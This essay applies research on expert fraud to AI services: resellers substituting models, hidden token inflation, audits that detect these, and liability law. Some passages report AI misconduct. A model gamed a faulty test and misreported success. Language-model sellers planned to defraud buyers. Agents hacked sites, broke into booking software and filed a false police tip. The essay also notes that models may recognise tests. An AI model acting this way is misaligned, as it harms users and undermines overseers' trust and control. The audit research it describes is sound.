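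Reimbursement clearly led drivers to cheat more passengers, but the evidence that it made rides much more expensive is weaker. In the first sample, drivers who overcharged a reimbursed passenger added €3.53 on average, compared with €4.81 for other passengers, though this difference was not significant. Averaged over all rides, overcharging came to about €1.24 per reimbursed passenger and €1.09 per other passenger, a gap of 15 cents, or about 1% of a typical €12 fare. The study's regression estimate, that reimbursement raised the price by 6.7%, was only weakly significant in that sample.

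The effect also differed between male and female assistants. In the first sample, reimbursement raised the overcharging rate from 14% to 37.5% for the men, but by less than two percentage points for the women, whom drivers already overcharged in about 31% of rides. Because there were only two assistants of each sex, the difference could reflect how those four people came across to drivers.

Balafoutas and colleagues attribute the result to weaker checking, since a passenger who will be reimbursed is less likely to notice a false charge or complain about it. Detours did not increase, they suggest, because a reimbursed passenger does not mind a higher fare but still minds arriving late. Overcharging, unlike a detour, also uses no fuel. They consider another explanation, that drivers feel less guilt about taking money from a firm than from a person, but argue that it cannot explain why only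 overcharging rose. This argument is weak, because a detour wastes the passenger's time while a false surcharge hurts only the employer, so a driver willing to harm a firm but not a person would also have overcharged more without taking more detours.

The effect is larger in computer repair. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter had undercover customers take computers to Austrian repair shops, and some told the shop that an insurer would pay. Insured customers paid about 80% more, according to Balafoutas and colleagues. Most of the difference came from overcharging for working time, although some shops also replaced parts unnecessarily. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, note similar evidence from Germany.

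These shops overcharged for labor hours, which are very hard for the customer to check. A customer can count the replaced parts but didn't see how long the repair took. An honest shop might replace a doubtful part more readily for an insured customer, because that customer doesn't pay for it, but this wouldn't explain billing for hours that nobody worked.

In a 2014 field experiment in China, Fangwen Lu found that doctors wrote significantly more expensive prescriptions for insured patients. In a laboratory experiment, insurance made sellers less likely to provide the right service, but it brought in more customers, and the market as a whole became more efficient.

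The party that pays can try to remove the seller's incentive. Balafoutas suggests that an employer could run its own cars with drivers on fixed wages, and compares this to health maintenance organisations that hire their own doctors. As with any fixed fee, this risks undertreatment.

### Garages, rivals and repeat customers

Many car owners use the same garage for years, while most taxi passengers meet a driver only once, so Henry Schneider tested whether the prospect of repeat business makes mechanics more honest. In his experiment, published in 2012, undercover researchers took a test vehicle to garages, posing either as one-time customers or as people who might come back. Overtreatment and undertreatment were both widespread, and the prospect of repeat business did not significantly improve the repairs. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that more than half of the repairs done during these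 visits were unnecessary, which matches an old US Department of Transportation estimate for all American car repairs.

Schneider's data also bear on the half-serious advice to choose an expert with a long queue. Rasch and Waibel (2015) note in *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?* that garages with more free capacity at the time of the visit were more likely to recommend a repair. The prospect of repeat business affected the fee for the diagnosis but not its quality, perhaps because customers can see only the fee.

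Rasch and Waibel instead used the German Automobile Association's (ADAC) regular checks on garages. ADAC recorded overcharging if a garage billed for more repairs than the faults it had fixed. To these data, Rasch and Waibel added the number of competing garages within ten kilometres, each firm's financial position, a cost-based measure of its competence, and its distance from the nearest motorway. Garages close to a motorway presumably serve more strangers and have less reason to protect their reputation.

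Only six of the 124 garages, about 5%, overcharged. Those with fewer competitors, weak finances, low competence or less concern for reputation were more likely to do so. But six cases cannot support many conclusions, as Rasch and Waibel recognise. Dividing the garages at random into two equal groups would split the six cases five to one or more unevenly about one time in five. The abstract of the later journal version of *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?* claims only that stronger competition reduces fraud, and treats the other three factors as controls.

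The effect of competition makes sense if customers can get second opinions. Suppose that a share h of customers have a serious problem, and that garages tell a share x of the others that they need the expensive repair. A customer who gets this news can go to another garage, where the expected saving is

x(1 − h) / (h + x(1 − h)) × (1 − x) × (difference in price)

The first factor is the chance that the problem is really small, and the second is the chance that the next garage is honest. In the earlier second-opinion example, a visit cost a third of a point and garages lied to a third of the customers with small problems. If a garage opens nearby and the cost of a visit falls to a fifth of a point, that share falls to about 13%, because customers are more willing to get a second opinion and lying is profitable less often.

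Competition may have the opposite effect if it drives garages into financial trouble. Kerschbamer and Sutter point out that the effects Rasch and Waibel found for the number of rivals and for weak finances may therefore oppose each other, leaving the overall effect of competition unclear. In the laboratory, competition without protection for buyers likewise increased both trade and undertreatment.

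Reputation has a clearer effect when the customer sees a definite result. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* examines vehicle emission inspections in California, where an inspector may have an incentive to misreport a car's condition to sell repairs. Customers were 30% more likely to return to a firm where their car had passed than to one where it had failed. Demand also responded to a firm's failure rate across all its customers. This gives inspectors a strong reason not to fail a clean car, but it also rewards them for passing a dirty one, because the driver wants the certificate and the pollution harms other people.

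The inspection results suggest why Schneider found so little effect. A car owner rewards what she can observe, and she cannot tell a needless repair from a necessary one. Rasch and Waibel mention a study of American restaurants by Jin and Leslie in which chains had better hygiene than independent restaurants, which they attribute to reputation. One branch's bad name can hurt a chain's other branches, whereas a single garage can lose only its own customers.

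### Dentists, doctors and financial advisers

Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent one patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Switzerland and counted any recommendation to treat as overtreatment. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that 50 dentists, or 28%, recommended treatment. The rate was significantly higher when the patient appeared to have low rather than high socioeconomic status.

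The study used a single patient, so every dentist saw the same teeth, but the 28% applies only to that patient. Another healthy patient, perhaps one with a slightly doubtful X-ray, might have received many more or many fewer treatment recommendations. The effect of status is better evidence, since a dentist's skill at reading an X-ray does not depend on the patient's clothes. Dentists may have expected a low-status patient to know less or be less likely to object. A more charitable explanation is that some dentists recommended early treatment because they doubted the patient would return for a check-up.

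Looking rich made little difference to how often taxi drivers in Athens took detours, or slightly increased it, while dentists in Switzerland made more needless recommendations to the patient who looked poorer. Status can signal both the ability to pay and the ability to notice fraud, and the balance between the two may differ by trade.

Other research on health care uses records of real patients. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite an American study by Baker, in which doctors who were not radiologists ordered many more MRI scans after they acquired scanners and could bill for the scans themselves. A study of Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, found that higher payments to doctors led to more medical services, especially those where doctors had the most discretion. In India, Das and colleagues also found that higher prices went with more extensive care. These findings fit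 the idea that incentives affect the diagnosis, but they do not prove fraud, because a better-paid doctor may simply work more thoroughly.

Information and the threat of a lawsuit also affect treatment. In the American research on births, the likelihood of a caesarean depended on whether the mother had a doctor or a lawyer in the family. In Kerschbamer and Sutter's interpretation, a doctor in the family reduces the information asymmetry, and a lawyer makes liability easier to enforce.

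The worst figures come from financial advice. When Anagol and colleagues sent people to ask insurance agents in India about life insurance, the agents commonly recommended products that earned them a high commission, and as few as 5% of recommendations suited the customer. Mullainathan and colleagues sent undercover clients to financial advisers in the United States and found that the advisers generally favoured products that served their own interests. Buying the wrong life insurance causes no breakdown that would reveal the mistake, so the customer may not discover it for decades.

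### Fraud or honest error

Many of these results could include honest mistakes. Schneider acknowledged that he "cannot rule out incompetence" as a cause of the bad repairs. A cautious mechanic may also replace a part that still works because it looks likely to fail soon. An observer who counts needless repairs cannot tell these causes apart.

Undercover studies can greatly confuse poor diagnosis with dishonesty, because a seller whose diagnoses are unreliable enough serves customers best by giving all of them the expensive service. In the laboratory market that Balafoutas and colleagues designed, 40% of customers have a major problem, and this policy is best if the diagnosis is right less than about 65% of the time. An undercover study of this market would find that these sellers provided needless service to 60% of their customers.

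The field experiments try to separate dishonesty from incompetence in several ways. Balafoutas and colleagues avoided most of the problem by studying taxi drivers. The German garage study looked only at bills for repairs that the garage had not carried out, which are hard to explain by incompetence. Other studies compare two scripts, such as one with an insured customer and one with an uninsured customer.

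Comparing scripts can mislead, because a script can change what an honest seller does. A driver may choose a simpler but longer route for a stranger who seems anxious, and the GPS logger will record a detour. An airport surcharge on a ride that never went near the airport is harder to explain innocently, so the findings on overcharging are better evidence of fraud than the findings on overtreatment.

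Habit may also explain some unnecessary repairs. A laboratory experiment by Beck and colleagues gave 96 car mechanics and 140 students the same role and told them exactly which repair was needed. Mechanics were more likely than students to provide an unnecessary repair, although the gap shrank over repeated rounds and was no longer statistically significant by the end. Kerschbamer and Sutter suggest that mechanics learn at work that customers seldom catch a needless repair.

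Uncertainty may also make cheating more comfortable. Balafoutas and colleagues observe that a seller who knows the diagnosis could be wrong has an excuse for choosing the more expensive service, though they could not test this idea. It would help explain why drivers in Athens took at least a short detour in about 45% of rides but overcharged in only 11%. Some of those detours were surely innocent, but a driver who did intend to cheat could defend a long route as a way around traffic and would have no such excuse for a false surcharge.

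### Which sellers cheat, and when they stop

Sellers differ widely, which averages can hide. *Individual Heterogeneity and Cultural Attitudes in Credence Goods Provision* (2020) finds that some taxi drivers almost never take detours, while those who take longer detours also take them more often. It suggests that cultural attitudes explain some of the difference. Sellers in laboratory experiments differed in a similar way, with some giving the right repair in every round at their own expense and others never doing so.

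If honesty is largely a stable trait, choosing the right seller matters at least as much as setting the right price. Kerschbamer and Sutter reach this conclusion about doctors, mechanics and computer specialists, and advise customers to pay attention to an expert's attitude towards them as well as to the expert's training. This advice is hard to follow, because customers cannot observe attitudes much better than they can observe repairs.

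Appealing to a seller's honesty can backfire. Bindra and Pearce (2022), in *The effect of priming on fraud*, had 40 testers take 600 taxi rides in Vienna, using scripts meant to make the driver think of honesty, dishonesty or a competitor. Mentioning honesty raised fares by 5.5%, through overcharging rather than detours, and the other scripts had no effect on fares. Passengers who mention honesty may sound worried and so seem easier to cheat, but the fare data are not enough to confirm this.

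Giving passengers better information seems more promising than appealing to drivers' consciences. Kerschbamer and Sutter propose that taxis display the route on a map, or charge a fixed fare on routes that strangers often take, such as the ride from an airport. Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi compared Uber, whose passengers can follow the route on their phones and rate the driver, with traditional taxis, and found that the platform reduced moral hazard in the choice of route. Dowlatabadi worked for Uber, so the result calls for some caution, but the study also reports an exception unfavourable to Uber. Its drivers were more likely to take a detour on airport routes when surge pricing was high and each extra kilometre paid more.

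### Comparing the trades

The table lists who received worse service in the main experiments and which circumstance was associated with a change in how often this happened. It also includes the German garage study for comparison, although its researchers observed the circumstances and did not vary them.

| Trade | Who fared worse | How sellers cheated or erred | What changed the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
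| Taxis, Athens, 348 rides | Passengers who admitted not knowing the city | Longer detours | Apparent ignorance of the route roughly doubled detours |
| Same rides | Foreigners | False charges | Overcharging 23%, compared with 6% for Greek speakers |
| Taxis, Athens, 400 rides | Passengers whose employer paid | Bogus surcharges | Overcharging 37%, compared with 20% |
| Taxis, Vienna, 600 rides | Passengers who brought up honesty | Overcharging | Fares 5.5% higher |
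| Garages, test vehicle | One-time and repeat customers alike | Needless and insufficient repairs | More recommendations when the garage had spare capacity |
| Garages, Germany, 124 firms | Customers of six garages | Bills for repairs not done | Less fraud with more rivals nearby, on thin evidence |
| Computer repair, Austria | Insured customers | Inflated working time, some needless parts | Bills about 80% higher with insurance |
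| Dentists, Switzerland, 180 visits | Patients who seemed to have low status | Needless treatment | 28% overall, higher for low status |
| Doctors, China | Insured patients | More expensive prescriptions | Insurance |

Many sellers are honest even when cheating is easy and profitable. Most drivers charged foreigners the right fare, 130 of the 180 dentists recommended no treatment, and 118 of the 124 German garages billed only for the repairs they had done. The standard theory would predict far more fraud. The Indian insurance agents and Schneider's garages are exceptions, and they work in trades where customers can hardly ever discover a bad recommendation.

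Sellers are more likely to defraud customers who seem ignorant. The evidence is strongest for taxis, where one added sentence that made the passenger seem ignorant doubled the detours, and less direct for births and dental care. Sellers responded to what they believed the customer knew, since the experimenters who played ignorant passengers knew the correct fare and could later measure the route.

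Fraud is more common in taxi rides, computer repair and prescriptions when a third party pays. This effect is different from the effect of customer ignorance. A reimbursed passenger in Athens may have understood the bill, but the driver expected the passenger not to dispute it, so information protects customers only if someone has a reason to use it.

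## What expert fraud looks like in AI services

The mechanic's three frauds have counterparts in AI services. A provider undertreats a user when it answers with a weaker model or less reasoning than the task needs. It overtreats when the model writes more tokens or an agent takes more steps than the task needs. It overcharges when it bills for a model or reasoning that it did not deliver. The user can read the answer but can't see which model wrote it or, often, the reasoning behind it.

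A service that secretly replaces an expensive model with a cheap one always overcharges the customer, and it also undertreats a customer whose task needed the expensive model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow" services, which are unofficial resellers of well-known models. The model that one reseller sold as GPT-4o mini answered like Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. The two models score almost the same on difficult multiple-choice science questions, 44.6% and 42.9%, so a customer with such questions would have lost money but little quality. On competition mathematics, GPT-4o mini scores 14.4% and Qwen2.5-7B only 3.3%, so a customer with those problems would also have been undertreated.

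### How prices shape each fraud

Suppose a customer sends 600 requests a month and a quarter of them need a strong model. Each request costs the provider 5 cents with the strong model and 1 cent with a weak one. The table shows the provider's monthly profit under three ways of charging, assuming the customer notices nothing and does not leave.

| What the provider does | Flat fee of $20 | Price is twice the cost | Price is 1 cent above cost |
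|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model for every request | $14 | $6 | $6 |
| Strong model only where needed | $8 | $12 | $6 |
| Strong model for every request | −$10 | $30 | $6 |
| Weak model for every request, sold as strong | $14 | $54 | $30 |

A flat subscription rewards undertreatment, as a fixed fee does in medicine, because the provider saves 4 cents on each request it sends to the weak model. Charging twice the cost rewards overtreatment, because the provider earns more from the strong model even on easy requests. An equal markup on both models removes the reason to prefer either, but it doesn't stop a provider from selling the weak model as the strong one.

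Billing by the token similarly encourages longer answers, since an answer three times as long earns three times the profit. The incentive is weaker for a provider whose computers are fully busy. Padding one customer's answer uses capacity it could have sold to someone else, just as a garage with a long queue gains little from needless repairs.

### Which model is answering?

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a statistical test of whether a service delivers the model it advertises. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compares the answers position by position. Suppose that two answers from the trusted copy agree in 12 positions on average, two answers from the service agree in 14, and one answer from each agrees in 9. The distance between the two sources is

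12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8

The distance between the two sets of answers would be close to zero if the models were identical. To learn how large a distance chance alone can produce, the tester repeats the calculation on answers that all come from one model, or on a shuffled mixture of the two sets.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test typically caught about 77% of the changes the researchers made on purpose, such as storing a model's weights with fewer digits to save money. In summer 2024 they applied it to 31 services from nine companies, all offering models that Meta had published. Eleven differed from Meta's versions, including four run by Perplexity and three by Amazon. Each test cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and its services all passed, but the researchers shared nothing with any provider before publication.

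A provider can evade such tests by cheating only some of the time. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) replaced 20% of the original model's answers with answers from a compressed model, and Gao's test did no better than chance. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Trained classifiers could not distinguish compressed models from the originals, scoring about 50%, and benchmark scores barely changed. Both results suggest that compression often does the customer little harm.

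Later tests have improved on this. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) runs the advertised model locally and calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. An honest provider's settings can make all the answers more or less surprising, so the method first corrects for any shift across the batch, then counts the answers that still stand out. When a provider substituted another model 10% of the time, the method usually detected it with 200 requests, which cost under 16 cents. It failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, and it works only for models whose weights are public.

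Unofficial resellers look worse than the companies in Gao's study. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 17 shadow services that 187 academic papers had used, and tested eight models from each of three services. They identified each model by its answers to probing questions, a method that was right 96% of the time on services they had set up themselves. Of the 24 offerings tested, 11 appeared to be a different model from the one advertised. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 84% for Google's own service.

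These mismatches are weaker evidence of fraud than they seem. In four of the 11 cases, the substitute was newer or larger than the advertised model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A dishonest seller has little reason to supply a better model, so these cases look more like careless routing or errors in the test. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues say their evidence does not establish intent.

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026), the most recent large audit, tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The researchers chose 25 questions that the real model answers correctly and cheaper models often miss, asked each one five times, and compared the answers with those from the developer's own service. Seven of the ten resellers that undercut the official price were less accurate than the developer's service, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more.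 A gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and the researchers did not pick the resellers at random. At the worst reseller, the model sold as Claude Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% on Anthropic's own service.

When Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of reseller and model 11 to 18 days later, seven changed from suspect to normal or the reverse. One reseller's GPT-6 Astra had matched OpenAI's in the first round. In the second, it sometimes answered that nobody had yet won the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature and sometimes gave the correct answer. This would happen if the reseller sent some requests to an older model, so a customer can't assume that the same model answers every request.

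An honest provider can also fail these tests. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that instructions a provider adds to every request can make an honest service look fraudulent. For agents, it proposes comparing the model's choice of tools instead of its wording. *CertClaim* (2026) objects that a change in instructions or settings may alter those choices too. In an early trial by Wu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 gave 6 correct answers out of 40 with an instruction about when to refuse, and 20 after they removed it. Even when a provider does serve a different model, it need not be fraud. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) lists misconfiguration and cost control as possible causes alongside misrepresentation.

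Most of these audits use the developer's own service as the honest baseline. They can therefore catch a cheating reseller, but not a developer that quietly weakens a closed model, because outsiders have no trusted copy to compare it with. They also test services that charge by use, so they provide little evidence about subscriptions, where providers have the most to gain from undertreatment.

### Paying for tokens

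Many models reason at length before they answer, and providers bill for this reasoning even when they show the customer only a summary. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example with 2,624 hidden tokens and an answer of roughly 330 tokens, so the customer could read only about a ninth of the billed output.

*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) uses the term "token inflation" for hidden tokens that raise the bill without necessarily improving the answer. The term covers two frauds. A provider overtreats when it makes the model reason for longer than the question needs, and it pays for the extra computing. It overcharges when it adds meaningless filler to the token count, which costs it almost nothing. Customers can't tell the two apart from the bill.

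Simple billing errors are the easiest to catch. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared the charges of ten gateways, which sell access to many developers' models, with their published prices. For GPT-4o, eight charged exactly what their prices and reported token counts implied. The other two charged 7.6% and 62.8% too much. One gateway whose bill was consistent reported 82% more output tokens than OpenAI's own service for the same prompts. It may have given longer answers, but checking that a bill equals price times token count cannot show whether the token count was reasonable.

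Wu and colleagues checked the reported token counts by sending identical requests to the resellers and to the developers. For one question, OpenAI counted 36 input tokens, while two resellers counted 4,416. Five of the 20 resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 tokens too many. Most of the surplus was cached text, which providers store and reuse, often at a lower price. The surplus was constant in size, which suggests that these resellers attach a long set of hidden instructions to every request, although false accounting would look the same. The researchers could compare account balances with reported usage at only one of the five, and that reseller did charge for the extra tokens.

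Needless length in the answer itself is harder to prove, because nobody knows how long the answer should have been. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, test for it by sending each question in two separate requests, one of which also asks for a longer answer. A normal service writes much more when asked to, while one that already pads its answers writes only a little more because it is close to its limit.

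In trials on four models with known padding, the method detected 85.1% of cases and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of honest services. Seven of 15 commercial services behaved as if they padded their answers. Users would struggle to notice this from quality alone, since padding made answers more than ten times as long in the trials but lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The commercial result does not prove fraud, because a model that became long-winded through training would probably react to the extra prompt in much the same way.

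Customers cannot see the text of hidden reasoning. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied three methods of auditing it and concluded that no audit can establish an honest token count if the seller supplies the evidence.

### The seller's fraud and the model's flaw

A model can cause the same harm as a fraudulent seller even when its seller has done nothing wrong. When GPT-5.6 Sol fitted its code to a faulty test and reported that all tests passed, the user got a defective program and a report that hid the defect. This is undertreatment, though nobody had told the model to do it and the buyer had received the advertised model at the advertised price.

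The audits of model identity would not detect this flaw. A reseller that faithfully delivers GPT-5.6 Sol also delivers its tendency to cheat, and still passes the audit. Someone has to plant a faulty test to find that tendency, as Ozer and Nti did. A fine can make a dishonest reseller switch back to the real model within the hour, but a fine can change a model's disposition only if the developer knows how to train the model differently.

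Some cases lie between fraud and accident. Suppose training happens to make a model wordy, and the developer notices. If the developer bills by the token, the wordiness raises its revenue, so it has little reason to fix the problem quickly. If it sells flat subscriptions, the wordiness costs it money, and it will probably fix the problem by the next version. The flaw is unintended, but the way the developer charges affects how long it lasts. A developer paid by subscription would likewise be slow to correct a model that gives up too early on hard tasks.

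This suggests a test that doesn't require knowing anyone's intentions. If pricing affects how long answers are, models sold mainly by the token should drift over time towards longer answers, and those sold mainly by subscription towards shorter ones. Customers limit the drift because they dislike long answers and slow agents.

### Do the habits of human experts carry over?

Athens taxi drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the city. An AI provider could discriminate in the same way, and it has much more information to judge by because it receives everything the user writes. Cai and colleagues describe the same kind of discrimination, in which a provider recognises an auditor's questions and answers them with the real model while cheating less informed customers.

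Models may also serve people unequally without any instruction to do so. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara tested this in 2024 by giving three models the same factual questions with short descriptions of the person asking. The models tended to answer less accurately when the description suggested that the person spoke weak English, had little education or came from outside the United States. A profit motive cannot explain this, because the models earned nothing from a wrong answer. They more likely picked up the pattern in training. Newer models have replaced all three, so the size of the effect today is uncertain, but the experiment is easy to repeat. Accuracy is a better measure of unequal treatment than length, because a shorter or simpler answer may be good service for a beginner.

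Reimbursed passengers in Athens also paid false surcharges more often. Employers pay for much of the AI that people use at work, and providers can tell this from a business account. This creates moral hazard for both the employee and the provider. An employee may choose the most expensive model for a trivial email, like a patient who overuses care because an insurer pays. The provider may also let an agent take needless steps because it expects nobody to question the bill, like a taxi driver who overcharges a reimbursed passenger.

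None of the audits above varied who paid, so there is no equivalent yet of the Athens result. In one respect the risk is greater with agents than with taxis. A passenger has to sit through a detour, but an employee can do other work while an agent takes 40 steps on a job that needs ten. However, a company is more likely to examine a single monthly bill for all its staff than scattered taxi receipts. Sending the same task from a personal and a business account would show which effect is stronger.

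Many human sellers are honest even when cheating is easy, and many AI providers seem to be too. Twenty of the 31 services that Gao and colleagues tested matched Meta's models, eight of the ten gateways billed GPT-4o correctly, and 11 of the 20 resellers in the latest audit showed no sign of lower accuracy in the first round. But a provider can pass a test and still cheat, particularly if it cheats on only a few requests. In Wu's simulations, replacing a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of the cheaper GPT-6 Luna escaped detection 96% of the time.

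The closest match to an honest seller is a model like Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated in Ozer and Nti's coding tasks. The comparison is imperfect because a model gives up nothing by being honest, whereas an honest mechanic gives up money. Models also seem to lack the ordinary decency that supports trade between strangers. In Erlei's markets, language models acting as sellers consistently planned to defraud buyers, while human sellers were more honest than pure self-interest would predict. The models were more honest when instructed to care about the buyer, which requires someone to write that instruction.

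### One seller, many copies

A passenger who meets a dishonest taxi driver will probably do better next time, because a city has thousands of drivers. Every copy of an AI model has the same dispositions, so a customer who opens a new conversation after a bad answer returns to the same expert. Everyone else uses that expert too, so a small change to one model can harm more people in a day than a dishonest garage does in decades. But every customer can also learn something from a single careful test of the model, whereas the researchers who studied Swiss dentists could learn nothing about a dentist they had not visited.

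Test buying is also far cheaper with AI services. The researchers in Athens had to pay for hundreds of taxi rides, while two hundred test requests to an AI service can cost less than the false surcharge on one ride. The tester can also change one word at a time and keep everything else the same, which is impossible with human test buyers because even a trained assistant never delivers a script in quite the same way twice.

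Cheap testing helps less if the seller or the model can tell the tester from a customer. A taxi driver had no reason to suspect that a lost tourist was part of an experiment, but a provider may recognise a standard benchmark, and a model may recognise a test of its behaviour. The best way to hide a test from the provider is to send requests that look like ordinary ones, as Chen and colleagues do. Hiding a test from the model is harder, because the unusual situation that would reveal a bad disposition may also reveal that it is a test.

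### AI as a second opinion

AI can also help customers check human experts. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to be useful where one side of a trade knows more than the other, such as in used cars, insurance and legal services. An agent can compare many sources for discrepancies at little cost, and it can give someone who buys a house once a decade the experience of a professional.

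The theory of second opinions suggests that AI could make lying by experts much rarer. In the earlier example, visiting another garage cost a third of a point, and mechanics lied to a third of the drivers with small problems. If an AI could give an equally good second opinion for a fiftieth of a point, the same formula puts that share at about 1%, because drivers would check so often that lying would seldom be profitable.

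It is a strong assumption that an AI model's opinion is equally good. A model can compare a taxi bill with the official tariff and spot a false airport surcharge, because all the evidence is on paper. But it can't inspect a car, so if it has only the mechanic's description of the fault, its advice is no better than what the mechanic chose to tell the customer. Erlei cites a field experiment by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter in which customers who could diagnose the problem themselves got no better service, while online ratings did improve service.

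A second opinion is also a credence good, and customers may be no better at judging it than people were at judging the algorithm in the dot-counting experiment. A patient who asks a model whether an operation is necessary may be trusting a model instead of a surgeon, when the model's dispositions are just as hard to check. Unlike the surgeon, the firm that runs the model does not sell operations, but it would still gain from the model recommending one if the hospital paid it a commission.

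Experts can use AI too, but better diagnosis does not guarantee better treatment. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (Erlei and Meub, 2024) describes an experimental market in which sellers could pay for an algorithm that raised the accuracy of their diagnoses to 90%. Without it, skilled sellers were right 75% of the time and unskilled sellers 50%. When buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, skilled sellers were less likely to pay for the algorithm, partly because some feared that buyers would take it as a sign of incompetence. Sellers who did pay tended to switch to prices that made the cheap treatment more profitable, which gave them a reason to provide it regardless of the diagnosis.

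## Whether liability and verifiability hold for AI developers

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's theory, a market for expert services can work well if sellers cannot leave a buyer's problem unsolved (liability) or if buyers can prove which service they received (verifiability). Each condition in the theory either holds or does not. For AI developers, liability may hold only in part, because a buyer may have a valid legal claim and still never receive any money.

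The mechanic example shows how reliable liability has to be. Suppose a garage charges 8 points for every repair and promises a refund if the car still does not run. On a car with a serious problem, it earns 2 points from the expensive repair and 6 from the cheap one, which does not fix the car. If drivers get the refund with probability q, the cheap repair earns 6 − 8q on average, which is less than the 2 points from the expensive repair only when q is above one half. So a garage whose customers get a refund one time in four will still do the cheap repair every time.

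A claim against an AI developer succeeds only if someone notices the failure, traces it to the model and proves the case, and the developer is able to pay.

### Noticing a failure and tracing it

Everyone would notice an attack that closed the banks, but smaller failures can go unnoticed even when they reach a government office. Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* that one of Anthropic's internal agents tried to fill in US State Department visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The agent left some fields blank, so nobody processed the applications, and the police treated the tip as spam. Anthropic apparently found both incidents months later while searching its agents' logs.

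OpenAI had a similar problem. According to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026), the company began reviewing how it reports such incidents after its agents hacked Wikipedia in Germany in the spring and the breakout went unreported. In cases like these, the developer holds the best evidence and would also have to pay, so it has a financial reason not to look very hard. In October the White House told AI companies to disclose known incidents and help repair the damage. That order strengthens the duty to report, but it doesn't cover incidents that developers haven't found.

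A victim who notices the harm may not know that an AI caused it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian whose AI agent allegedly broke into booking software and removed another customer to get him a place in a full fitness class. That customer probably saw only a cancelled booking. If an agent steals records from an online shop, the owner sees an intruder who could be a criminal, a criminal using an AI, or an AI acting on its own.

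Even when the victim knows which agent was responsible, several parties may be liable. Axios lists the model's maker, the cloud provider, the company that customised the agent and the user who gave it the task. Each can blame another. The developer might say that the customer's instructions caused the attack, and the customer might say that the model would have attacked anyway. Settling that dispute requires knowing what the model would have done under different instructions, which depends on its disposition. The researchers who replayed the Mythos 5 incident tried to answer a question of this kind, but they had the transcripts, the model and several months.

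Large harms are more likely than small ones to be investigated thoroughly. Police forces and security firms will spend months investigating an attack that shuts down a power grid, but nobody will spend that long on a harm involving a fitness class.

### Proof under European law

The European Union's revised product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they took care. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Models already on sale by then stay under the old law, which dates from 1985 and does not mention software. A correction of 7 May 2026 replaced the original wording, "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on 9 December under neither law. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* still gives the original wording.

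Member states have to write the directive into national law, and some are late. A survey updated in August found that Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted their laws and eight other countries had published bills (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

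The directive makes proof much easier. The claimant must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but once the claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to hand over its evidence. The court presumes a defect if the developer refuses, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect is likely. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions.

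Suppose a health app built on an AI model tells a patient to take ten times the safe dose of a drug. The malfunction is obvious, and a court would probably presume a defect. Now suppose that, over many weeks, the app agrees a little too readily with a patient who would rather not see a doctor. No single message looks wrong, so the patient has to rely on the developer's test results, and the developer may never have tested for flattery.

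Under the development-risk defence, a developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of science at the time. Freeman and colleagues count nine countries that have chosen to keep the defence, including Germany and the Netherlands, while Finland's draft leaves it out. The defence seems well suited to a disposition that appears only under a condition nobody has thought of, but it depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what the developer knew. Now that Ozer and Nti have run their faulty-test experiment for $14.23 and AISI has published its simulations of attacks on outsiders, in September, a developer whose model cheats or attacks in the same way will find it hard to argue that the defect was undiscoverable. Each published test of dispositions narrows the defence, which helps even buyers who never read the test.

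The directive's main gap is that it covers few kinds of harm. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not purely professional, and loss of private data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand must pay for harm to people but not for money lost. A firm whose agent deletes its business records has no claim under the directive. If a cyberattack closed the banks for a week, most of the losses would be commercial, so the directive would not cover them either.

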